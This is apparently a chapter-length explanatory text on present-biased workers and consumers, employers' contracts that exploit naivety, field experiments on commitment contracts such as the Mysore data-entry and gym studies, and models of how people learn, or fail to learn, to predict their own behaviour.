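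The employer also has to know β. A worker with β = 0.8 who signed the menu above would start the career as soon as she could, and the employer would earn nothing from her after the probation. An employer that can't tell workers apart offers several menus and exploits some workers less. Englmaier and colleagues note an exception when more than half of the workers have β = 1/2 and the rest are time-consistent. The employer then does just as well by offering everyone the same menu and letting the time-consistent workers have the career. Seeing colleagues get promoted therefore doesn't prove that the offer is good for a naive worker.

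### As retirement approaches

If the job has a fixed end, the employer has fewer good years to promise. In the example, her pay depends on how many periods remain after the current one:

| Periods remaining | Her pay |
|---|---|
| No end | 64 |
| 10 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 74.2 |
| 2 | 76.8 |
| 1 or 0 | 80 |

With one period left, a career starting then would consist only of the probation, so it can't tempt her and the employer has to pay her in full. Her output stays the same throughout unless the pay floor binds, in which case younger workers also work harder.

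Englmaier and colleagues point out that older workers do tend to be better paid relative to what they produce, but they also mention a rival theory that predicts the same pattern, in which young people work hard to show employers how good they are. Evidence that people's careers fall short of their expectations is also inconclusive. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2016), an earlier draft of the same paper, cites a survey in which fewer than half of young people reached the occupation they had expected, even when they stated their expectations at 25. Some of those who fell short may have procrastinated, but others may have overrated their ability or believed an employer that broke its word.

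### Why the loss from effort doesn't shrink

In this job, the worker does the efficient amount of work unless the floor on pay binds, and the employer gains what she loses. Gottlieb and Zhang study a case in which the work itself is inefficient. An agent must complete a fixed total amount of effort by a deadline, and the burden of effort rises more than proportionally with the amount she does in a period. The agent has all the bargaining power, so nobody profits at her expense.

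Suppose the job takes 7 units of effort over three periods, e units in one period cost e², and again β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Spreading the work evenly would be best for her and would cost 16.3. A fully naive agent signs a contract that requires 1 unit in the first period and then offers a choice:

- The baseline requires about 3.46 units in period 2, at a cost of 12, and nothing in period 3.
- The alternative requires 2 units in period 2 and 4 in period 3, at costs of 4 and 16.

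The naive agent expects to choose the baseline, which excuses her from part of the work. But in period 2 the alternative seems to cost 4 + 8 = 12, the same as the baseline, so a small incentive makes her postpone work. She does 1, 2 and 4 units, at a total cost of 21. A sophisticated agent does 1.4, 2.8 and 2.8 units, at a total cost of 17.6.

Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the naive agent always divides the work as a time-consistent agent would if its discount factor were βδ instead of δ. With these numbers she does twice as much in each period as in the one before. Calculating the total cost relative to an even split shows what happens in longer contracts:

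| Periods | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 3.34 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 1.01 |

With consumption the naive agent's loss vanished as the contract got longer, but here it grows.

The difference comes from where the baseline puts the pleasant and unpleasant parts. The baseline must attract today's self but deter tomorrow's, so it should put anything unpleasant in the next period and anything pleasant after that. For consumption, that meant a large payout at the end, so each self weighed spending today against the same distant date, and β affected only the last period. For effort, the baseline puts all the remaining work in the next period, so each self weighs work today against work tomorrow, discounted by β. This repeats every period, so the discounts multiply and the weights on successive periods are 1, β, β² and so on.

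The virtual contract uses both methods at once, since it puts an unpleasant probation next and the good pay after it.

### When the employer is the biased one

An employer can be present-biased too. It may sincerely plan to train a new worker and then cancel the training when it has to pay for it, just as a naive agent signs up for a task and then doesn't do it. A worker who foresees this will put little value on a promise of training unless the contract makes it binding, and a sophisticated employer might want such a contract.

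Economists have studied this case much less. *Time-inconsistent contract theory* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2023) mentions Halac and Yared's model of fiscal policy by a time-inconsistent government, and examples by Cetemen, Feng and Urgun that pair a time-inconsistent principal with a time-consistent agent. Hernández and Possamaï study a sophisticated agent and a time-consistent principal. They expect the reverse case to be simpler in one respect, because the principal has to track only one extra quantity, the utility the agent expects from the rest of the contract. They leave the case in which both sides are time-inconsistent to later work.

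### An experiment with data-entry workers

Whether employers can use such menus depends on whether workers are present-biased about effort and whether they know it. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, studied both questions in a 13-month experiment with full-time data-entry workers in Mysore, India. Workers typed information from scanned images for 0.03 rupees per correct field, plus 15 rupees for turning up. On an average day they entered about 5,300 fields and earned 173 rupees (roughly $2.65). The main results cover 102 workers over eight months.

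All the workers were paid weekly, but Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned each one a payday of Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. This let them separate the effect of an approaching payday from that of the day of the week.

They also varied the terms from day to day. On some days workers earned the usual rate. On others they had a target, and if they missed it they earned only half the rate on everything they had entered. Economists call such a contract dominated because it never pays more than the usual terms for the same output. On half of all days the workers could choose their own target, either that morning or the evening before, and a target of zero meant the usual terms. On a quarter of days the experimenters set the target.

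#### Effort near payday

Output and earnings were 8 percent higher at the end of the pay week than at the start. In a separate test, a 33 percent increase in the piece rate raised output by 11 percent, so the payday effect was as large as that of a 24 percent raise. Kaur and colleagues calculate that ordinary impatience could explain this effect only if workers discounted the future by 4 percent a day, which compounds to a factor of about 1.6 million over a year.

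But the β-δ formula doesn't fit well either. It predicts a jump in output on payday, when pay is no longer in the future, whereas output rose gradually through the week. A true hyperbola fits better because it also falls between one and two days ahead. The gradual rise also suggests that people weren't just coming in to collect their money.

#### Choosing a penalty

When workers were present and could choose a target, they set a positive one 36 percent of the time. Having the choice raised average output by 2 percent, which implies a gain of about 6 percent on days when they set one, the same as an 18 percent raise would have produced.

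Workers also chose sensible targets. They missed their chosen targets only 2.6 percent of the time, although Kaur and colleagues estimate that they would have fallen short of them 9.1 percent of the time under the usual terms. When the experimenters set the targets, workers missed them 8.6 to 14.1 percent of the time. The two higher imposed targets raised output, but workers lost so much in penalties that their earnings didn't rise significantly.

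The strongest evidence comes from comparing workers. Those whose output rose more than average on paydays were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a target. The option also raised their output more than it raised that of the other workers, who gained nothing from it. The difference was 9 percent of average output. Kaur and colleagues measured the payday effect only on days with the usual terms, so the payday effect and the response to the option don't come from the same days. The option helped these workers less on paydays, when their self-control problem was smaller.

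#### What the workers knew about themselves

If people chose targets for self-control, they must have had at least some sophistication, like members of Christmas clubs. But a partially naive worker may also choose a target, perhaps one that is too low, so the choice doesn't reveal β-hat. Refusing a target is even less informative, since a worker may refuse because she is time-consistent, because she is naive, or because a slow network could cost her half a day's pay.

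After the first month, workers with large payday effects still took up only 32 percent of offers, counting absences as refusals. A quarter of this group had chosen no targets in their first ten days, and after two months these workers were 15 percentage points more likely to choose one. Workers with small payday effects chose targets less often as they gained experience. The workers apparently got better at recognizing their bias, but the payday effect itself didn't change. Kaur and colleagues call the evidence on individual learning only suggestive.

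One prediction failed. Workers should have wanted stricter targets the evening before, when all of the next day's work was still in the future, than in the morning. On average they chose much the same targets at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that by morning workers knew more about the speed of the network and whether they had missed their bus. Consistent with this, workers at reliable computers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose a target in the evening, while those at unreliable ones were slightly less likely to. Kaur and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the main prediction had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the payday results.

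Workers may have chosen targets for other reasons. They may have misunderstood the terms, but they averaged 93 percent on a quiz about them. They may have wanted to impress the managers, but they knew the job was temporary and they would get no reference letter. Some may enjoy having a goal, which would explain some of the demand for targets but not why it was greatest among those who worked harder near payday. A shortage of cash could explain part of the payday effect, but not why workers would accept a penalty.

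Kaur and colleagues conclude that an employer and a worker with a self-control problem partly want the same thing, since both want her to work harder tomorrow. They suggest that fixed hours, minimum output and close monitoring may help her as well as the firm. In Englmaier and colleagues' model, the employer profits because the worker doesn't understand her problem. Both views can be right if workers differ, because a sophisticated worker may value a strict employer while a naive one pays for a career she never starts. The office in Mysore offered no career, so its workers could test their forecasts every day and see the result in their weekly pay. Someone who plans to apply for promotion next year has far fewer chances to find out that she won't.

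## The voluntary commitment contract: who wants to be bound

The targets that data-entry workers in Mysore set for themselves are commitment contracts. Such a contract removes options or imposes a penalty and has no financial upside, so a time-consistent person has no use for it. A flat-fee gym membership doesn't qualify, because it also suits a time-consistent person who expects to go often. Laibson gives everyday examples in his lecture, such as blocking distracting websites or promising colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by Friday night. Economists have often treated signing a commitment contract as proof of sophistication.

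### Who should want a stake

Suppose a gym visit takes 14 units of effort on the day and brings a benefit worth 20 later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On the day the benefit feels like 10, so she stays at home, although by her long-run preferences she would gain 6 by going. In advance, a friend offers to hold some of her money and return it later only if she goes. What she does depends on her forecast:

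- If she is sophisticated, she hands over 8. On the day, the benefit and the refund together feel like half of 28, or 14, which is just enough to make her go. She gets the money back and gains 6.
- If she is fully naive, she expects to compare 14 with 20 and go anyway, so she sees no point in the offer.
- If she is partially naive with β-hat = 0.6, she expects to stay at home without a stake and to go with a stake of 4, since 0.6 × 24 is 14.4. On the day, going feels worth only 12. She stays at home and loses the 4.

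Heidhues and Kőszegi described this trap for partially naive people in 2009. She could avoid it by staking much more than she thinks she needs, but she would then lose a large sum whenever she stayed at home for a good reason.

### When effort varies

Days when the effort exceeds the value of the visit are enough to eliminate a sophisticated person's demand for a commitment contract. Suppose a visit is worth 20 and the effort is equally likely to be 6, 14 or 30. She goes without help when the effort is 6, needs an added incentive when it is 14, and should stay home when it is 30.

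A stake of 8 now gains her 6 on a third of days and costs her 8 on another third, so she loses 0.67 on average. With a smaller stake she would stay at home on the middle days too and lose the money twice as often. A stake of 40 would get her to the gym every day, but on the hard days she would put in 30 units of effort for a benefit of 20, and her average loss would be 1.33. She does best with no stake at all. The table shows how the offer looks to people with other beliefs about themselves:

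| β-hat | Smallest stake she thinks would work | Average gain she expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | +0.89 |
| 0.7 or more | None needed | 0 |

Only the person who thinks her present bias is moderate signs the contract. If her β is really 1/2, she stays home on the middle days as well as the hard ones and loses 2.22 on average. The more severe a person thinks her bias is, the larger the stake she needs and the more she expects to forfeit on hard days.

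Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why commitment contracts are rare in ordinary life. In his model of procrastination, a person's demand for commitment depends on how much the cost of her time varies, how costly delay is, how naive she is and what the commitment costs. With realistic numbers, commitment often costs her more than the benefit she perceives, and he concludes that demand for it is "a special case rather than the general case".

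*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. Suppose the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 20 percent more than its benefit, so that a person should stay home on one day in six. Someone with a β-hat of 0.8 then gains nothing from any penalty, or even from a contract that forces her to go every time. The result mainly requires that days when she should stay home are at least as common as days when she should go but expects not to.

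Fines and compulsion are crude ways of restricting someone whose needs may change. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best restriction on a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but also to learn something about her needs before she spends. They found that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings.

Suppose she has 100 to divide between spending and saving, with logarithmic utility. In advance, she wants to spend 50 in an ordinary month and 60 in an expensive one, when spending matters 1.5 times as much. When the month comes, she gives savings half weight and would spend 67 or 75 instead. If the two kinds of month are equally likely, the best minimum for savings is about 44. She then spends 56 either way, which is slightly too much in ordinary months and slightly too little in expensive ones, but she never pays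 a fine.

The best contract can still include fines. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, corrected two of the earlier paper's results and showed that the best contract sometimes makes the person waste money, possibly when her need is greatest.

### What gym members wanted, expected and did

Carrera and colleagues ran their experiment in 2015 and 2016 with 1,248 members of a gym affiliated with a private university in the American Midwest. To measure β and β-hat separately, they needed to know how often members wanted to go, expected to go and actually went.

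Members first forecast their visits over the next four weeks, with no payment and with payments of $1 to $12 a visit. Carrera and colleagues then randomly assigned payments to most members and counted visits from the gym's card records. Without payment, members expected to go 11.5 times on average but went 7.2 times. With $7 a visit, they expected to go 17.7 times but went 13.3 times. The researchers chose not to reward accurate forecasts, because a member who knew her bias could then have used a high forecast as a commitment device.

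To find out how often people wanted to go, the researchers asked how much each payment scheme was worth to them. A time-consistent member who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must also value the change in her behavior. On average, members expected to make 12.9 visits if paid $1 for each, and valued that offer at $18.30. Some may simply have liked being offered a reward, so the more cautious estimate leaves out the first dollar per visit. It implies that members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit their later selves made.

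Combining these answers in a β-δ model gave an average β of 0.55 and an average β-hat of 0.84, so members were aware of roughly a third of their bias.

### Signing up to go more and to go less

In a separate set of questions, members chose between $80 outright and a commitment contract that paid $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The contract could never pay more than the outright $80, but 49 percent chose it. In the first two of the experiment's three waves, members also considered targets of 8 and 16 visits.

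In the last wave, the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to randomly chosen members. It increased visits by 3.5 among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. Even so, 35 percent of the members who had wanted it missed the target and got nothing.

Researchers would usually take results like these as evidence that people know their weaknesses and that contracts help them. But Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member went fewer than 12 times.

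| Target | Chose "at least" | Chose "fewer than" | Share of "at least" group who also chose "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A person trying to control herself can't want to lose $80 for going 11 times and also for going 12 times. Yet almost half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, and people who accepted either contract were more likely to accept the other.

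Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge complicated offers. Some may also like saying yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something worthless. When few people want an option, random mistakes make it look more popular than it is. If 5 percent want a contract and 10 percent of all choices are mistakes, 14 percent will choose it.

The members don't seem to have been careless or confused about which contract was which. Only 3.5 percent failed an attention check, and leaving out everyone who failed any check lowered demand for the "fewer than" contracts from 31 to 30 percent. Members who expected to go often were more confident of meeting the "at least" target and less confident of meeting the "fewer than" target. The "fewer than" contract was nearly as popular among members who expected to exceed its limit by several visits, so not everyone chose it because they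 would have met the terms anyway.

Signing up therefore provides little information about β-hat. Members who placed a higher value on changing their own behavior were only slightly more likely to take the "at least" contracts. Members who overestimated their attendance more were also more likely to take them, the opposite of what we would expect if demand came from self-knowledge.

In the last two waves, half of the members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by four visits in four weeks. The average β-hat was 0.78 among these informed members and 0.86 among the uninformed, while β was 0.54 in both groups. Informed members valued changing their behavior more, but their demand for the "at least" contracts was 8 percentage points lower than the uninformed group's 52 percent. This fits the example with three levels of effort,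 where lowering β-hat from 0.6 to 0.5 makes the stake unattractive.

About half of the people who took an "at least" contract refused its opposite. Some of them may have wanted commitment, but they did not value changing their behavior any more than other members did.

### Whether the contracts helped

According to the estimated model, members who took the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69, judged by their long-run preferences. They gained some health, but many forfeited the $80. If we treat the forfeited money as a transfer to someone else instead of a loss, offering the contract produces a gain of $1.21 per member, including those who refused it. Paying everyone $1.90 a visit would raise attendance by the same amount and produce a gain of $4.39.

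The payment does better partly because it reaches everyone, and one extra visit from each of two people is more efficient than two extra visits from one person. It also gives people the same incentive every day, whereas members under the contract put off their visits at the start of the month and crowded them in at the end.

These figures depend on the model, including its assumption that long-run preferences are the right measure of welfare. They also come from one gym and one choice about $80 of the researchers' money. Carrera and colleagues accept that larger stakes might lead to fewer mistakes, and that people may choose better with practice, as the workers in Mysore seem to have done.

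### Savings accounts that lock and savings plans that fine

Carrera and colleagues compiled take-up rates from 33 studies of commitment contracts. On average, 22 percent of people accepted a contract with a penalty when their own money was at stake, compared with 47 percent when the researchers supplied the money. Contracts that removed an option were more popular, and 42 percent of people accepted them when their own money was involved.

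Ashraf, Karlan and Yin ran the best-known study of this second kind with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen, and 202 of them (28 percent) opened one. After a year, the savings of all the clients offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. The link between present bias and opening an account was weak. Women who looked present-biased in questions about money were more likely to open one, but this didn't hold for men, or for women when the questions were about rice or ice cream.

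John, also working in the Philippines, offered a savings plan with regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for giving up. 27 percent accepted, and 55 percent of those defaulted. John's preferred explanation is that they had set penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems, as the partially naive person does when she stakes 4. Clients who seemed time-inconsistent were less likely to sign, as one would expect if some of them knew that the penalty wouldn't work. John also offered a locked account, which 42 percent took. A lock may frustrate a saver who overestimates her self-control, but she doesn't pay a fine for it.

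### Deadlines that students set themselves

A deadline is free to set, but it removes the option of waiting for a better day. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students at New York University to alphabetize long lists of words. Some had one week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Some students could set their own binding deadlines, some in the three-list version had to meet evenly spaced ones, and the rest had only the final date.

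Among students who could set a deadline, 31 percent set one for the single list. When there were three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set one for the first, depending on the session.

| Share of lists completed | Own deadlines allowed | Imposed deadlines | Final date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.1% | (not tested) | 45.6% |
| Three lists | 36.8% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The difference for one list could be due to chance, since there were only 81 students. For three lists, students who could set their own deadlines did significantly worse than those who had only the final deadline. Many began shortly before a deadline and made mistakes, and the software told them that the list contained an error but not where. Students without early deadlines could try again later. Bisin and Hyndman think students overestimated their ability to finish and to keep going after a failed attempt, and so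 overestimated how useful deadlines would be.

They also report that present-biased students procrastinated when they had one list but kept pace with the others when they had three, which suggests that repeated tasks helped them control themselves. This finding is less secure, because they counted a student as present-biased if survey answers suggested that the student would probably set a deadline. That method assumes that wanting a deadline is a sign of present bias, which the gym members' choices call into question.

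Their result seems to conflict with a 2002 experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, in which students with deadlines did better and 73 percent of a class chose to set some. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the class data and found a significant gain only in final grades, not on the assignments with deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch's second experiment did find better work with deadlines, though students also liked the task less. Students in the 2002 class could spread their work over many days, whereas Bisin and Hyndman's participants had to finish each word list within two hours of starting it.

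### Contracts with and without money in Stockholm

If people often lose their stakes, a contract without a stake may be safer. Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023), in *Put a Bet on It*, compared contracts with and without stakes in a randomised trial with 1,629 members of a large gym chain in Stockholm. A control group received no offer. Everyone else could sign a contract with themselves, choosing how many visits to make each month and for how many months, up to four. The "soft" group's contract had no stake. In the "hard" group, people who signed could also stake their own money, which would go to a charity of their choice if they missed the target.

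More than 80 percent of each group signed. In the hard group, 41 percent of those who signed agreed to add money, with an average stake of 542 kronor (about $60). But about a third of those who agreed never transferred the money, so only about 118 of the 532 people in this group had money at risk.

Over the first four months, the hard group went to the gym 21 percent more often than the control group, or 1.14 more visits a month. The soft group went 8 percent more often, or 0.46 more visits a month, but this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.085) and is no longer significant after adjusting for members' characteristics. In the following four months, the hard group still went about 10 percent more often than the control group, a difference that is also only marginally significant.

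These averages cover everyone who received an offer, including people who refused it. If the money caused the whole difference between the groups, the 118 people who paid must each have made about three extra visits a month. This is plausible because the 12-visit contract in the American experiment had a similar effect. But Spika and colleagues found no significant link between how much people staked and how often they came, so the offer itself may have caused part of the difference.

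The contracts most helped people who had been exercising no more than once a week. Their visits rose by 78 percent with the hard offer and 54 percent with the soft one. People with low scores on a psychological test of self-control were more likely to sign but did not benefit more. Signs of present bias in people's choices between hypothetical sums of money at different dates did not predict who signed.

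Most people who signed aimed too high. Only 19.6 percent in the hard group and 15 percent in the soft group met their target. Someone who misses a soft target loses nothing and keeps the benefit of any extra exercise. Some of those who missed a hard target lost several hundred kronor, and Spika and colleagues did not estimate whether the extra visits were worth that much to them.

A fully naive person won't look for any of these contracts, but she may end up bound anyway. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people may choose an organisation because its members have done well in the past, without working out why. If those members did well because of strict rules, a naive person who joins for their results will be bound by the same rules.

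## The agent that learns to predict itself

Experience may make naive people more sophisticated, as it seems to have done for some of the data-entry workers in Mysore. But a person who keeps missing her own forecasts may blame her lapses on something other than her self-control instead of correcting the forecast. And some people who look present-biased may have no self-control problem and just foresee the future poorly.

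### Replacing the plan with the record

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe a procedure that trains a naive agent into a sophisticated one. The agent has to do something once, at any date from 0 to T. The procedure works like this:

1. Record what the untrained agent would do at every date.
2. Let the agent choose again at every date, but make it assume that its later selves will do what the record shows, whatever it had planned for them.
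3. Replace the record with the new choices, and repeat until they match the sophisticated agent's.

We can apply this to the worker with β = 1/2 who must write a report on one of four Saturdays, at a cost of 3, 5, 8 or 13 respectively. The first Saturday is date 0, so T = 3.

| | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | wait | wait | wait | write |
| After one round | write | write | wait | write |
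| After two rounds | wait | write | wait | write |

In the first round she knows that she would leave the report until the fourth Saturday, so waiting seems to cost half of 13, or 6.5. Writing it would cost less than that on either of the first two Saturdays but 8 on the third, so she would write it on the first or second but wait on the third. In the second round she knows that she would write it on the second Saturday. Waiting on the first Saturday therefore seems to cost 2.5, which is less than 3, so she waits until the second, as in the sophisticated plan.

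The procedure never needs more than T − 1 rounds. The agent has no choice at date T, so at date T − 1 it has no future choice to mispredict, and even the untrained agent chooses as a sophisticated one would. After one round, it also has the right forecast at date T − 2 and chooses correctly there. Each further round corrects at least one earlier date, so the choice at date 0 is correct after at most T − 1 rounds.

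Hu and Zhou treat the number of rounds as a measure of how time-inconsistent the agent is, but stronger present bias doesn't always mean more rounds. For a job that can wait up to eleven periods, takes 10 units of effort, and brings a later reward that shrinks by 4 for each period of delay, their formula gives ten rounds for an agent with β = 0.6, six for β = 0.5, and only two for β = 0.3. A strongly biased agent would put the job off for a long time even with full self-knowledge, so its sophisticated plan is closer to its naive one.

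Further training can also make the agent worse off. The worker's cost falls from 13 to 3 after one round, then rises to 5 after the second. If the films are instead treats worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, the untrained agent takes the third film, the agent with one round of training takes the second, and the agent with two rounds takes the first, which is worth the least.

The procedure also assumes that the agent knows what she would do at dates she never reaches. After one round, the worker writes the report on the first Saturday, so she never finds out that she would now write it on the second. If she learned only from the Saturdays she lived through, she would keep writing it on the first, because she would still expect to leave it until the last if she waited. The film lover isn't protected in this way, because the film she sees in each round teaches her what leads her to choose an earlier one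 in the next.

### Blaming the parties

Hu and Zhou's agent treats its past behavior as evidence about its later selves. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) studies an agent that remembers what it did but not why. This agent never doubts its β-hat, so when its behavior surprises it, it looks for another explanation.

Suppose a student decides each week how many hours to spend at parties. In an average week the first hour is worth 10 to her, and the value of more time falls by 1 with each hour. Every hour also costs her 8 later, in lost sleep and study. By her long-run preferences, she should stay for 2 hours. With β = 1/2, she counts the later cost as 4 on the night, so she stays for 6. If her β-hat is 0.75, she expects to count it as 6 and stay for 4.

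Weeks differ, and she judges each one by giving equal weight to what parties are usually like and to signs of how good this week's will be. Afterwards she remembers how long she stayed but has forgotten the signs. Her reasoning then goes wrong:

1. She remembers staying for 6 hours and is sure that she counted the later cost as 6, so the parties must have seemed worth 12.
2. The signs make up only half of her judgment. To raise it from 10 to 12, they must have pointed to a value of 14.
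3. She makes the same mistake every week and comes to believe that parties are worth 14 on average.
4. In an average week she now judges the parties to be worth 12, halfway between her belief and the true signs. She subtracts 4 and stays for 8 hours.
5. Her forecast is 14 − 6, which is also 8, so nothing surprises her any more.

In general, her estimate of the average value ends up too high by

(β-hat − β) × κ / (1 − l),

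where κ is the later cost of an hour and 1 − l is the weight she gives to the week's signs. Heidhues and colleagues call the resting point a self-observation equilibrium, and prove that the agent's beliefs converge to it.

A sophisticated student with the same β stays for 6 hours. The naive one stays for 8, as long as a sophisticated student with a β of 0.25 would. That is too long even by her own preferences at the party. The same mistake can lead a person who skips exercise to conclude that exercise is unusually unpleasant for her, and so to skip it more. It can also lead a smoker to conclude that smoking helps him concentrate, and so to smoke more.

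This holds only for choices about how much to do, and the mistake can help with choices about when to do it. Suppose a fully naive person with β = 1/2 divides a day's work between now and later. Each time she puts work off, she concludes that her free time at that moment was twice as valuable as it really was. She then expects her later free time to be twice as valuable as it will be, and present bias halves that estimate, which makes it correct. If her busyness varies in the same way in both halves of the day, she divides the work exactly as a time-consistent person would. Under other assumptions, she does too much work early.

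Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, estimated an average β of 0.82 in an online experiment with tedious work. Participants believed that other people's β was 0.87 and their own was 1.03, so they recognized present bias in others but not in themselves.

### Apparent sophistication

Economists usually count people as sophisticated if they predict their own behavior correctly. The experienced student passes that test. An economist who measured her the way researchers measured gym members would correctly estimate her β-hat at 0.75. But because she makes no forecast errors, the economist would conclude that her β is also 0.75, when it is 0.5. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication.

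If people learn the truth about their bias, β-hat should fall towards β, but if they learn an excuse, the measured β should rise towards β-hat.

Payday borrowers provide some evidence that experience helps people predict their own behavior. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks and compared the answers with state-wide records, which earlier loan studies had not done. Borrowers put the chance at 70 percent on average, and 74 percent of the control group borrowed again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average.

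The estimates of β and β-hat were 0.73 and 0.92 among inexperienced borrowers, and both were 0.86 among experienced ones. The gap closed mostly because β was higher, as Heidhues and colleagues' model predicts. But the two groups were different people, so part of the difference may come from who keeps borrowing. Allcott and colleagues offer another explanation, that borrowers knew their bias all along and learned how painful repayment would be.

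The choice between these readings affects policy. In Allcott and colleagues' model, borrowers get 89 to 96 percent of the benefit from payday loans that a time-consistent person would, and a ban would leave them worse off. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this conclusion is too optimistic, because a borrower who predicts her debts accurately may still be borrowing for reasons she has talked herself into.

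An experiment in Munich points the other way. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, had 187 people do tedious work online on two dates and asked them how likely they were to complete at least 20 of 40 screens. Before doing any of the work, participants gave themselves a 61.4 percent chance of doing so on the second date. After the first date they lowered this to 53.7 percent, and 43.6 percent did it. They were still too optimistic, but they had revised their forecasts by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, given their initial beliefs. In the published version, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) conclude that such updating would eventually eliminate naivety.

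Some participants also switched from positioning sliders to counting zeros, and they learned just as well. This fits poorly with the model of Heidhues and colleagues, in which the agent returns to its initial optimism in every new setting. But the two tasks were similar, and a participant who had wrongly concluded that she hated tedious work would also have predicted doing less of it on the second task.

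The experiment lasted only three weeks, so people had little time to forget what they had done. Over longer periods, they may not remember their behavior reliably enough to learn from it. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) reports that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than time-consistent ones did, and suggests that people may remember their choices as more virtuous than they were.

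### Seeing the future badly

All of these agents have a β below 1. In Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, the agent is perfectly patient and still looks present-biased. To decide about a future event, it imagines what the event will be like. The mental picture is right on average but noisy, and noisier for events that are further off. A rational agent gives a noisy picture less weight and relies more on what such events are usually like. Its estimate is

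usual value + D(t) × (imagined value − usual value),

where D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance/variance of true values). If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbola that psychologists fitted to people's choices. If every future event is equally hard to picture, and the present is clear, the formula reduces to the β-δ model with δ = 1. Noise as large as the true variation would give β = 1/2.

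In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver sees a distant pothole. Swerving costs 2 and hitting it will cost 4. But most potholes cost about 1, and with a noise variance nine times the variance of true values, D is 0.1. On average the driver estimates a cost of 1.3, which is less than the cost of swerving, so the driver hits the pothole without being lazy or weak-willed.

Such an agent also reverses its choices. Suppose α = 0.1, the usual value is 0, and the agent chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes ten periods later. Twenty periods before the first reward, they seem worth 3.3 and 3.75 on average, so the agent usually prefers the larger one. When the first reward is available, it is worth 10 and the second seems worth only 7.5.

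A sophisticated agent would pay to prevent that reversal. This agent has no reason to, because it expects to choose better when it can see both rewards more clearly. An observer who knew the true values would want to hold it to its earlier choice in this case, but on average across the choices it might face, it does better by waiting for more information. Like a naive agent, it refuses commitment, but not because it is mistaken about itself.

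Experience also affects this agent differently, because it learns to picture the future more accurately and its apparent impatience fades. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided unpleasant work between now and later more patiently when they first had an hour to think. They also cite monkeys that seem to discount rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task set up as foraging. Information helps such agents more than a commitment contract does.

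Noisy foresight can't fully explain the payday borrowers' behavior. Allcott and colleagues offered them $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks. On average, borrowers valued the offer 30 percent more than a time-consistent, risk-neutral person would have, which suggests that they wanted help restraining themselves. Gabaix and Laibson accept that noisy foresight and present bias can operate together.

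### Changing the terms

People who correctly predict their own behavior under familiar contract terms may know themselves well, remember what they did before, or be giving an excuse that happens to fit. Researchers can test which by changing the incentives, asking people what they will do now, and checking whether their forecasts change as much as their behavior does. The test needs only a forecast and a record of behavior, so researchers could also try it on a language model that predicts its own choices.

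Memory alone can fail badly. Suppose the trained worker has learned that she writes the report on the second Saturday, but hasn't learned her β. Then the last film is replaced by a worse one, so that missing it costs 9 instead of 13. On the first Saturday she waits, expecting to write the report on the second. On the second Saturday she compares a cost of 5 now with half of 9, or 4.5, and waits again. She writes it on the last Saturday, at a cost of 9. A worker who knew that her β was 1/2 would have foreseen this and written the report on the first Saturday. After one more round of training, the trained worker also writes it then.

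The student with an excuse makes a different mistake. Suppose the later cost of an hour at a party rises from 8 to 12:

| Stage | Naive student's forecast | Naive student's hours | Sophisticated student's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to parties, cost 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Experienced, cost 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Just after the cost rises to 12 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Long after | 7 | 7 | 4 |

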